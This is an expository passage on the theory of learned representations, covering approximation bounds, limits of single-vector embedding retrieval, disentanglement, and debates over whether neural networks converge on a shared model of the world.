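Fixed features can be a handicap even when the learner knows the entire function and only has to approximate it. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) compares two ways of approximating a function of d variables by a weighted sum of n features. In the first, the features are fixed and only the weights depend on the function. In the second, the features are the units of a neural network with one hidden layer, and they can be adjusted to the function as well.

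The class of functions is the same in both cases. We can think of each function as a sum of waves. If we multiply each wave's height by its frequency and add up the results, the total must stay below a fixed limit. The class therefore includes rapid waves only if they are shallow.

With n adjustable units, the average squared error can be of order 1/n for every function in the class. With n fixed features, there is always some function in the class for which it is at least of order (1/n)^(2/d). For two variables the rates are equal. For ten variables and an error of 1%, the network needs about 100 units and the fixed list about ten billion features, if we ignore the constants. (These can matter, because for some functions the constant in the network's bound is itself very large.)

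The lower bound comes from a counting argument much like the one for learnability. Given 2n orthogonal waves, the fractions of each that n fixed features can reproduce add up to at most n, so at least one wave is no more than half reproduced. In d dimensions, there are roughly m^d waves with at most m oscillations in each direction, so 2n waves require m to be about (2n)^(1/d). These waves can have a height of about 1/m and still belong to the class, so the squared error is at least about 1/m², which is (1/n)^(2/d) up to a constant.

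We can choose the network's units to suit each function, so they don't have to cover all these waves at once. For each function in the class, there is a large collection of units whose average output equals the function. If we draw n of these units at random and average them, the expected squared error is of order 1/n, whatever the number of variables, just as the error of an opinion poll depends on the number of people polled and hardly at all on the size of the country. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected error, so some set of n units achieves this rate.

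This doesn't show how to find the units. In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron bounded the error of networks fitted to N examples. This bound falls roughly as √(d log N / N), which compares well with traditional methods when d is moderately large. But someone still has to find a network that fits well, and ordinary training may not find one.

If the features stay fixed, more examples don't help beyond a certain point, because the approximation error remains even when the function is completely known. Adding features reduces this error, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adjustable features avoid this growth, but the representation then differs for each function.

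### Easy classes without a good linear code

Barron's class is still very large, but a fixed code can fail even when it is designed for only a few possible labelings. Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002) showed in *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces* that this happens for most small classes if the learner has to separate the codes with a linear boundary.

A class of n labelings of n inputs is easy to learn if its VC dimension is below some fixed number, since the number of examples that empirical risk minimisation needs then doesn't grow with n. The designer knows the whole class and may place the inputs anywhere in a space of r dimensions, as long as every labeling in the class corresponds to a flat cut. This is always possible in n dimensions, by giving each input its own axis. But flat cuts can then produce every possible labeling of the inputs, so this representation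 gives no basis for generalising.

For most classes the designer can't do much better. Among classes with VC dimension below 2d, all but a vanishing fraction need more than about n^(1 − 1/d − 1/2^d) dimensions as the number of inputs, n, grows. For a VC dimension below 20, the exponent is about 0.9, which gives about 250,000 dimensions for a million inputs, although the result is asymptotic and leaves out constant factors.

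The proof compares two counts. We can write a class as a table of yeses and noes, with a row for each labeling and a column for each input. About 2nr numbers determine the positions of n points and n cuts in r dimensions, and a 1985 theorem implies that these positions can produce at most roughly n^(2nr) different tables.

There are many more tables with a low VC dimension. If the VC dimension is at least 2d, some 2d inputs receive every possible combination of labels, so at least 2^d rows have a yes for all of the first d of these inputs. A table with no such 2^d-by-d block of yeses therefore has a VC dimension below 2d. Changing a yes to a no can't create a block, so one block-free table with z yeses gives 2^z block-free tables. The number z can be as large as about n^(2 − 1/d − 1/2^d). For the cuts to produce a substantial share of these tables, 2nr log₂n must be about as large as z, which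 gives the bound on r.

A large number of dimensions need not be a problem for a support vector machine, because another guarantee depends only on the *margin*, the distance between the cut and the nearest point when all points lie within distance 1 of the centre. But Ben-David and colleagues prove that for most of these classes the margin is also tiny in any number of dimensions. It is not much larger than 1/√n, the margin obtained by giving each input its own axis. The results on dimension and margin both hold even if every cut may put a small share of the inputs on the wrong side.

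Even one of the simplest classes has no code whose margin stays large as the class grows. Suppose a bowl is tasty if it is below some temperature, and there are n possible temperatures. This class has VC dimension 1, and a one-dimensional code can represent every threshold as a cut. If a code gives every threshold a margin of γ, then the perceptron, which corrects its cut after each mistake, makes at most 4/γ² mistakes. But an opponent who always asks about the middle temperature of those still in doubt can force any learner to make about log₂n mistakes, so γ is at most about 2/√(log₂n). This is a mild limit, since it is about 0.45 for a million temperatures and falls very slowly as n grows.

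The result about most classes is far more severe, but as with Igel and Toussaint's count of closed classes, we can learn little from it about the classes people actually choose. Ben-David and colleagues make this point themselves when they ask "who cares about the vast majority?" if most of the important classes fit well. Some familiar classes do fit. For example, rules like "hot and not reeking" need only one dimension per yes-or-no feature, so 40 dimensions are enough for 2^40 kinds of bowl.

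People prefer linear separators because computers can find them quickly, but for most hypothesis classes, using them means losing the guarantee that empirical risk minimisation has on the original class.

### One vector for each document

Many search systems rely on a fixed code of this kind. An *embedding model* turns each document into a list of numbers, its *vector*, before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, the model turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's vector. Each question is in effect a new task of labeling every document as relevant or irrelevant.

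Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions the vectors need if every set of k documents out of n has to be the answer to some question. They give every vector length 1, and require each relevant document to score at least 2γ higher than each irrelevant one. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

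where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k documents.

To see why, take two questions with different answers. Some document i belongs only to the first answer, and some document j only to the second. Document i scores at least 2γ higher than j on the first question and at least 2γ lower on the second. Since the vectors of i and j are at most 2 apart, the two question vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the C(n, k) question vectors therefore don't overlap. They all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of each small ball, so C(n, k) is at most (1 + 1/γ)^d.

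With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale systems typically use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

This result depends on the margin. Without it, four dimensions are enough for all pairs, however many documents there are. Suppose we number the documents and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For the pair a and b, we use the score −(t − a)²(t − b)², which is 0 for documents a and b and negative for all others. This expands to a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so a question vector made of the weights ranks the documents correctly. But if there are 50,000 documents and the question is about the first two, the third scores −4 and the last about −6 × 10¹⁸. Once we scale the vectors to length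 1, a tiny rounding error would erase the difference between the second document and the third.

Real questions may not require every combination of documents. QUEST, a test collection, has 325,000 documents and 3,357 questions with about 20 relevant documents each, while the number of possible sets of 20 is about 7 × 10⁹¹. Weller and colleagues reply that test collections are small because they are expensive to make, and that people can connect almost any documents with "and" and "or", as in a search for novels from 1849 or by George Sand. People could therefore ask for many more combinations than test collections include, but this doesn't show that they want most of them.

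### The LIMIT test and the replies to it

To test real systems, Weller and colleagues made LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short documents about what invented people like and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two relevant documents, drawn from a group of 46 that has 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents. The table gives the percentage of relevant documents that each method returned among its first two or first 100 results.

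| Method | 46 documents, first 2 | 50,000 documents, first 2 | 50,000 documents, first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, one vector per document | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini Embeddings, one vector per document | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, many vectors per document | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25, word matching | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

Promptriever scored highest of the six single-vector models tested. BM25 does well because the questions and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the smaller collection with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90% and was lower than most single-vector models' scores.

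The theorem doesn't explain these failures. For all pairs of 46 documents and γ = 0.1, it requires only three dimensions, and Promptriever has 4,096. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. A 32-dimensional model that they trained on the test questions themselves returned 85.5% of the relevant documents among its first two results. A 1,024-dimensional model trained on similar questions about other things returned 1.0%. So suitable vectors exist, but the models did not learn to produce them for new questions.

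Two replies from 2026 support this reading. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of dimensions needed for nearly the best possible margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, n. If every set of k documents must be retrievable, the number of dimensions needed is of order k log(n/k), and no smaller order is enough.

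They also show that in this case the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), even with unlimited dimensions. For sets of k = 100 documents that is 0.05, half the margin in Weller and colleagues' example. So 425 dimensions is a correct lower bound for their example, but no number of dimensions would achieve its margin of 0.1. Longer vectors remove the limit only if the margin is allowed to shrink as the sets grow.

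Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured how much of the difficulty comes from the document vectors. They left these vectors unchanged and used the correct answers to compute a good vector for each question. The computed question vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly all of the 20 datasets, including LIMIT. Trained models that produced the question vectors from the text rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, one such model learned the training questions perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the relevant documents for new questions, even though all 46 relevant documents had appeared in training.

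Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task where learning the question vectors is provably hard. In a simple version, each digit of the right document's code records whether the question contains exactly one of two particular keywords, so changing one word can lead to a completely different document. A small network can produce perfect question vectors, but a learner that uses the data only through averages, as ordinary gradient training does under certain conditions, needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance. The theorem is about an artificial task and does not establish that the real datasets are hard for the same reason.

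Representing each document with several vectors helps more than lengthening a single vector. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for each piece of text in a document, and matches each piece of the question with the most similar piece of the document. After training on LIMIT, it retrieved 99.8% of the relevant documents for new questions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs a family of tasks where single vectors must be exponentially large to rank the documents correctly, while collections of vectors need only polynomial size.

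A system can also wait for the question before it represents the documents. Weller and colleagues gave the 46 documents and all 1,000 questions together to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, and it answered every question correctly. But such a system has to process the documents again for new questions, which takes too much computation for a first search through a large collection. Fixed vectors are attractive because a system can compute them once and reuse them.

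### Factors that unlabeled data cannot identify

In all these cases, the learner or the designer knew something about the tasks. Many researchers have hoped to find a good code from unlabeled inputs alone, by looking for the separate factors that produced them, such as the position, size and colour of an object in a picture. A code is *disentangled* if each of its numbers corresponds to one such factor. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from unlabeled inputs without assumptions about both the learner and the data.

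Suppose all eight kinds of oatmeal are equally common. Hot, bright and reeking then behave like three independent coin tosses, and so do a, b and c, which also take all eight combinations equally often. Independence therefore can't identify the underlying factors, and someone who sees any number of bowls, but no verdicts, has no evidence that either set of features is more basic than the other.

Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers factors that vary continuously. Suppose houses are scattered around the well, and their distances east and north are independent and follow the same bell curve. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the two new coordinates are also independent and follow the same curve, though each mixes east and north. For other distributions, we can convert each factor to a bell curve by matching percentiles, turn the axes, and convert back. The mixed code then has exactly the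 same distribution as the original.

More data cannot help, because even perfect knowledge of how often each input occurs leaves both codes possible. Adding dimensions doesn't help either, since the theorem holds for any number of factors greater than one. But a little information about the task can be enough. If one of the six features x, y, z, a, b and c determines whether a bowl is tasty, we can identify that feature from the verdicts on the bowl that is only hot, the one that is only bright and the one that is only reeking.

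Whether the mixture does any harm also depends on the learner. One that can cut only on a single coordinate may need the original axes to find the houses east of the road, while one that can make a straight cut in any direction does equally well with either pair of axes.

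## Whether good representations of the actual world agree

People who build codes for practical use care only about the actual world. There, a single code may have to serve many tasks, such as naming the animal in a photograph, judging how far away it is and predicting what it will do next. In the terms used so far, the inputs come from one fixed source, and the environment class consists of the tasks people actually set. Many codes fit a single known task perfectly, but having many tasks narrows the choice. Some researchers think it narrows to one code that large neural networks are already approaching.

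### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things; photographs and sentences correspond to those shadows. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text share no inputs, but both kinds of input come from the same world.

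Two networks can encode the same information in completely different numbers, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network encodes similarly. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar codes in a vision network, and for its caption, the ten others with the most similar codes in a language model. The score is the share of the ten that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pictures. Two networks with identical lists score 1, and two with unrelated codes score about 0.01.

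Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another. Those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had codes more similar to one another than the weaker networks did.

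"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, each new task rules out some representations, so fewer work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Second, a larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to compute the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, so they should pick similar representations from those that remain.

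The argument from tasks correctly implies that adding tasks can only shrink the set of adequate codes. But more than one may remain, because the learner that reads the code can often undo the difference between two codes, such as a rotation of a map's axes. The argument from size assumes that a best code exists. The argument from simplicity assumes that the same things are simple for different networks, which is plausible for networks of similar design but less so for others.

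Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is provable. The world is a series of events, and every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, which belong to no other event. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together in time. It does this best if the inner product of the codes for a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

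where P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b. Suppose rain and umbrellas each make up 10% of observations, and 5% of nearby pairs are rain followed by an umbrella. The ratio is then 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5, so the two appear together five times as often as they would by chance. These probabilities are the same whether the learner sees pictures or reads sentences, because each picture corresponds to exactly one sentence. Both learners therefore arrive at the same inner products.

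Real observations of different kinds do not correspond one to one. Touch conveys the shape of an object but not its colour, and it is hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that two representations can agree only as far as their inputs share information. In support, they found that language models agreed more with vision networks when given longer, more detailed captions.

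### Agreement by chance

Larger networks can look more alike than smaller ones even if their codes are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. One is width, the number of components in a code. Suppose two codes have d₁ and d₂ components, all independent random numbers with variance 1. In a sample of n inputs, some components of one code will vary with components of the other by chance, and the expected sum of their squared covariances is d₁d₂/(n − 1). As a result, at a given sample size, the chance level of *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), a common measure that compares the complete tables of similarities between inputs, grows roughly in proportion to the width. The chance level for shared neighbours doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours.

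The other reason is that deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Each layer of a network has its own code, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find how high the score gets by chance. If τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, a score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.25, a score of 0.30 becomes about 0.07.

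Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same kind of test as before. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that rotates one code onto the other as well as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Even when two networks placed the same inputs near each other, the distances between those inputs differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours and on nothing stronger.

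*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a statistical model of why networks could agree on neighbours but not on distances. In the model, each object has a few attributes from a long list, such as being furry or having wheels. Each network gives every attribute a direction in its code, nearly perpendicular to the others, and a weight that can vary from object to object. The similarity of two objects is roughly the sum, over the attributes they share, of the products of their weights. A cat and a dog share many attributes, so they are close together in any network with enough data and little noise, but how close depends on the weights, which differ between networks.

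The same paper traces some of the remaining disagreement to a lack of data. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, roughly as expected if the noise in a word's code falls with the square root of its frequency. More data could therefore improve agreement somewhat, even with the same networks.

### How fine the agreement is

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the one most similar to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so a vision network and a language model can both pick it even if their representations have little in common. In a set of millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose and the language model can find a caption about the same model of car, so they pick different cars even though both choices are sensible.

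Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured how agreement between vision and language networks changes with the size of the set from which neighbours are drawn. With ten neighbours, agreement fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pictures to 0.008 when the neighbours could come from a set of 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Chance agreement also falls as the set grows, and 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. But two identical codes would score 1 at any size, and pairs of networks trained on the same kind of input remained about as similar in the larger set. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that, among recent language models, better models no longer agree more with vision networks.

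The decline depends on keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a set of 1,024, but less than one in a million of a set of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1% as neighbours, agreement remained stable. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore attribute at least part of the decline to the test becoming finer. This seems right, but it does little to defend the idea of a single shared code, because models that shared one would also agree on the finer test.

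Another problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis is that shared neighbours and CKA differ both in range and in whether they use distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences. For a long-range measure that ignores distances, it used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. With 1,024 inputs, each code's tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

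They then gradually required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. If the rescaled lengths are l₁ and l₂, a shared link counts for

exp(−|ln(l₁/l₂)|/τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. A link that is 1% longer in one code than in the other counts for 0.99 when τ is 1, for 0.37 when τ is 0.01, and for practically nothing when τ is 0.0001. If lengths did not matter, better networks agreed more, even after correction for chance, both on neighbours and on the links of the tree. The more strictly the lengths had to match, the weaker the agreement and the flatter the trend. So the important difference, according to You and colleagues, is between relations and distances, and convergence on relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

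The tree score is mostly another measure of shared neighbours, so it is less of a long-range measure than it appears. The tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it would close a loop that contains another, longer link at the same point. Removing the longer link would then leave a shorter tree, but the tree is by definition the shortest. In the networks Shi and colleagues studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared.

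Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. In LLaMA-1, a family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute this reversal to the chance level, which grows with the effective dimension of the codes. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the correction did not change the trend's sign. It is therefore still unclear whether codes converge in their distances as well as their neighbours.

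*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that any answer also has to state which differences between codes do not count. Suppose two codes count as the same whenever a linear map turns one into the other. If a code has 1,000 independent components on 1,000 inputs, a linear map can turn it into any other code on those inputs, so convergence is guaranteed and uninformative. If distances between encoded inputs have to match exactly, hardly any two networks will count as the same. The answer also applies only to the inputs tested, because two codes can agree on Wikipedia pictures and disagree on X-rays.

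### A theorem about agreement

In October 2026, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proved the hypothesis under stated conditions. The proof concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which are self-supervised networks that learn to give similar codes to inputs that the trainer pairs as views of the same thing. A further constraint prevents them from giving every input the same code.

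The jeweller's four kinds of stone illustrate the proof. Suppose all four are equally common and the trainer pairs stones exactly when they have the same colour, whatever the date. The code assigns one number to each kind, and these numbers must have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The best code gives both green kinds the same number and both blue kinds the same number. The two conditions then leave only 1 for green and −1 for blue, or the reverse. One network takes photographs of the stones as input and another takes descriptions, but both are solving the same problem, so they end up with the same code except perhaps for the sign.

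The general theorem covers any number of networks, each with its own kind of input. It assumes that every input fully determines the state of the world that produced it, that any two given states are paired as often for one network as for another, and that the best code is unique up to a rotation. The networks' best codes then agree up to a rotation, because a problem about photographs can be restated as a problem about descriptions of the same states.

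For codes of k numbers, uniqueness depends on a table K that records how often the trainer pairs each two states, adjusted for how common they are. Apart from a constant, the best code consists of the k leading eigenvectors of K, which are the patterns that vary least between paired states. It is unique up to a rotation if there is a gap δ between the k-th eigenvalue and the next. If two networks have different tables K₁ and K₂, and δ is the gap in K₂, the root-mean-square distance between their codes after the best rotation is at most

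2√2 √k ‖K₁ − K₂‖ / δ,

where ‖K₁ − K₂‖ measures the largest difference between the tables in any direction.

But this theorem does not favour green over grue. If the trainer pairs early green stones with late blue ones, and early blue with late green, both networks will learn to separate grue from bleen, and they will agree just as well. The choice of pairs determines which differences the networks ignore, as do the alterations that Dubois and colleagues studied.

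Balestriero and LeCun tested how much the pairs matter on a collection of photographs with five captions each. They trained one network on the photographs and several others on the captions. The table shows how closely the photograph network and each text network agree on ten nearest neighbours.

| How the text network learned | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Paired different captions of the same photograph | 0.062 |
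| Paired altered versions of one caption | 0.047 |
| Predicted the next word | 0.042 |
| No training | 0.010 |

Two captions of one photograph share little except the scene, so the network learns to ignore wording. Two versions of the same caption also share its wording, which can't be worked out from the photograph. With more data, a text network with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. This is good evidence that agreement depends on what a network learns to ignore and not only on its size. But 0.184 is far from 1, and the test is the sparse one that Koepke and colleagues criticised.

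Another of their experiments suggests that a network that agrees more with a good network need not represent the world better. DINOv2, a widely used vision network, learned from pairs of crops of the same photograph. Balestriero and LeCun trained two networks on video, one on crops of a single frame and one on different frames of the same clip. Under their theory, different frames make better pairs because they share less besides the scene. DINOv2 nevertheless agreed more with the network trained on crops (0.144 to 0.132), which had learned to ignore the same things as DINOv2.

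### What an agreed code is about

Even perfect agreement would not settle what the shared code stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) supports this objection with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an animal has an internal state that occurs whenever it sees a dog, but also sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. People would normally say that the state stands for dogs and that the horse is an error. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", so correlation alone cannot explain why the horse counts as an error. Finding the same state in a second animal, with the same errors, would not explain it either.

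Landau and Keren look for the answer in a representation's function. On several theories of mental representation, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it and on what makes that use succeed. If the animal uses the state to find dogs to eat, and goes hungry when the state leads it to a horse, then applying the state to the horse is an error. They suggest that researchers examine what a code does in particular tasks, as well as comparing codes in the abstract.

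Landau and Keren also take Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance as a sign that the worry has practical consequences. But accidental agreement and Fodor's problem seem to be different problems, because accidental agreement becomes rarer with more inputs, whereas Fodor's problem remains even if two codes agree about every possible input. Landau and Keren's point is strongest against the claim that convergence reveals the structure of reality. They accept that the evidence is compatible with the more modest claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful codes, and their point does not count against that claim.

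### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always observes the current one. After each action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that never change. There are at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest that any agent could achieve.

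Suppose pressing a lever turns on a lamp with probability P. We offer the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways: by pressing the lever 100 times and seeing the lamp come on at most r times, or by pressing it 100 times and seeing the lamp come on more than r times. Its first action has to show which of these it is trying for. A competent agent will choose the more likely one. If we repeat this with larger and larger values of r, the agent's choice will switch near r = 100P, which tells us P. Richens and colleagues use either-or goals of this kind to estimate every transition probability in the environment from the agent's choices alone. The error in each is at most

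√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 1/2, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Estimates for rare events can still be badly wrong. If P is 0.001, with the same n and δ, the bound is about 0.005, or five times P. If the agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, even perfect choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

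*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion for agents that see only part of their environment.

This is a strong reason to think that a wide range of tasks forces an agent to learn about the world, but a weaker reason to expect two agents to have the same code. The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, and an agent can store the same probabilities in many ways. The theorem also takes the list of states as given, so we cannot use it to decide whether the agent should divide stones into green and blue or into grue and bleen.

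The theorem also limits how many environments one agent can handle. Richens and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the agent's choices alone, so the same choices always give the same estimates. Suppose the lamp comes on 30% of the time in one environment and 70% of the time in an otherwise identical one. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate would have to be within about 0.07 of both 0.3 and 0.7, which is impossible. So no single rule for choosing actions can meet the standard in both environments from the start. An agent could still find out which environment it is in by pressing the lever, but it would have to make some choices before it knew.

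### When concepts must translate

In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) ask when two agents' concepts must be translatable into each other. They assume that the agents make the same predictions about what they will observe but may explain those observations with different hidden variables.

Suppose a cook makes a pot of oatmeal, with or without salt, fills two bowls from it, and adds a random topping to each. Once we know whether the pot contains salt, we can learn nothing more about one bowl by tasting the other. We can also find out whether it does by tasting either bowl. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with these two properties a *natural latent*.

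Now suppose another agent has a different hidden variable that also accounts for everything the two bowls have in common, so that the bowls are independent given its value. But one bowl is salty exactly when the other is. Two independent things that always match cannot vary, so the value of the other agent's variable must determine whether the pot contains salt. The other agent therefore knows whether the pot contains salt, however it encodes that information. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a version of this still holds when the two properties are only approximately true.

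Many worlds have no variable like this. If the bowls come from different pots and match only 90% of the time, the only features they always share are those that every bowl has. An agent could then explain the correlation in several ways that cannot be translated into one another. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions. Someone who expects emeralds to stay green and someone who expects them to be grue do not meet that condition, even if they agree about every emerald so far.

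### Fitness and truth

These results suggest that successful agents will tend to represent the world accurately. Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) argue nearly the opposite in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. They consider a creature that must choose between two places using a signal from each. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of each place and chooses the place whose state would be better for the creature. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the place whose signal has the higher expected payoff.

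Suppose the smell of one pool indicates that its water is fresh with probability 0.6 and useless with probability 0.4, while the smell of another indicates that its water is certainly stagnant. Fresh water is worth 10, stagnant water 7 and useless water nothing. A creature with the truth strategy takes the first pool to be fresh and goes there, for an expected payoff of 6. A creature with the fitness-only strategy goes to the second pool and gets 7.

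The theorem is that, with N possible perceptions, the fitness-only strategy is strictly better than the truth strategy with probability at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities. This bound is about 78% for ten perceptions and 98% for a hundred. Hoffman and his colleagues conclude that evolution would drive accurate perception to extinction.

But the fitness-only strategy by definition chooses the best option given the signals, so no strategy could do better on average. The truth strategy loses because it keeps only the most probable state for each signal. A creature that knew all the probabilities could calculate the expected payoffs and do as well as the fitness-only one. It would also have a more accurate picture of the pools than the creature with the truth strategy.

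Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the theorem counts over a huge class, in this case all payoff functions. It considers these functions one at a time, as if a creature had only one way to benefit from what it perceives. Berke and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Someone may want a stick as firewood at one moment and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same. In their evolutionary simulations, the fittest perceptual systems became more accurate as the number of independent goals increased.

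Suppose each goal labels each of the eight kinds of oatmeal good or bad by a coin toss. A code can give two kinds the same symbol without causing errors only if their labels match under every goal. With one goal, any given pair matches half the time, so the code can merge many kinds. With ten goals, the probability that a given pair matches under all of them is 1/1,024. There are 28 pairs, so there is at least a 97% chance that the code has to keep all eight kinds apart.

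This supports Berke and colleagues against the claim that perception need only track payoffs, but it also shows the limits of the argument from many goals. All 40,320 lossless codes keep the eight kinds apart, and these random goals give no reason to put any two kinds closer together than any other two. Goals provide such a reason only if they have something in common, such as usually requiring the same choice about bowls that differ only in smell. People's tasks can therefore narrow the choice of code further than variety alone does, but only because they are not an arbitrary collection.

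### Agreement in one world and reliability in others

If further tests showed that all good networks agree almost perfectly, one possible explanation would be that they have the same biases. Nearly all large networks come from a small community of researchers who copy successful designs. Huh and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of convergence, along with the aim of making machines that think like people. If shared biases are the explanation, the same networks would probably agree in other worlds too, but their shared representation could suit those worlds badly.

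The other explanation is that the world determines the code. The code would then be useful because it reflects which things occur together in this world. In a world where people carried umbrellas only in sunshine, rain and umbrellas would no longer have similar codes. The idealised proofs also imply that the code depends on the world. In Huh and colleagues' proof, the inner products change when the probabilities change, and in Balestriero and LeCun's, the code changes when the leading eigenvectors of the table of pairs change. So stronger evidence that the world determines the code gives us less reason to expect the same code to be best in other worlds.

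One could tell the explanations apart by training different networks in the same artificial world, and then training the same networks in worlds with different regularities. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did something like the first half in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. The networks had the same design but received their images through different vision networks. Those that used one of three kinds of transformer mostly became more alike during training. One that used a convolutional network did not, even though it was trained in the same environments on the same task.

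The convolutional version was also much worse at some of the tasks. In one that required pushing an object into place, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the baseline version. So it may have differed because it had learned less about the environment. But Li and colleagues also found that similarity and success at planning did not always go together, which suggests that the design of the vision network also had an effect.

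Agreement is still useful evidence about this world. If networks with very different designs learn similar codes, those codes are less likely to be quirks of one design, and someone with a new task of a familiar kind has more reason to try them. But all the networks learned from past data. If Goodman's date arrived and every newly examined emerald turned out to be blue, networks that had agreed perfectly about emeralds would all be wrong, and no one could have predicted the error from their agreement.
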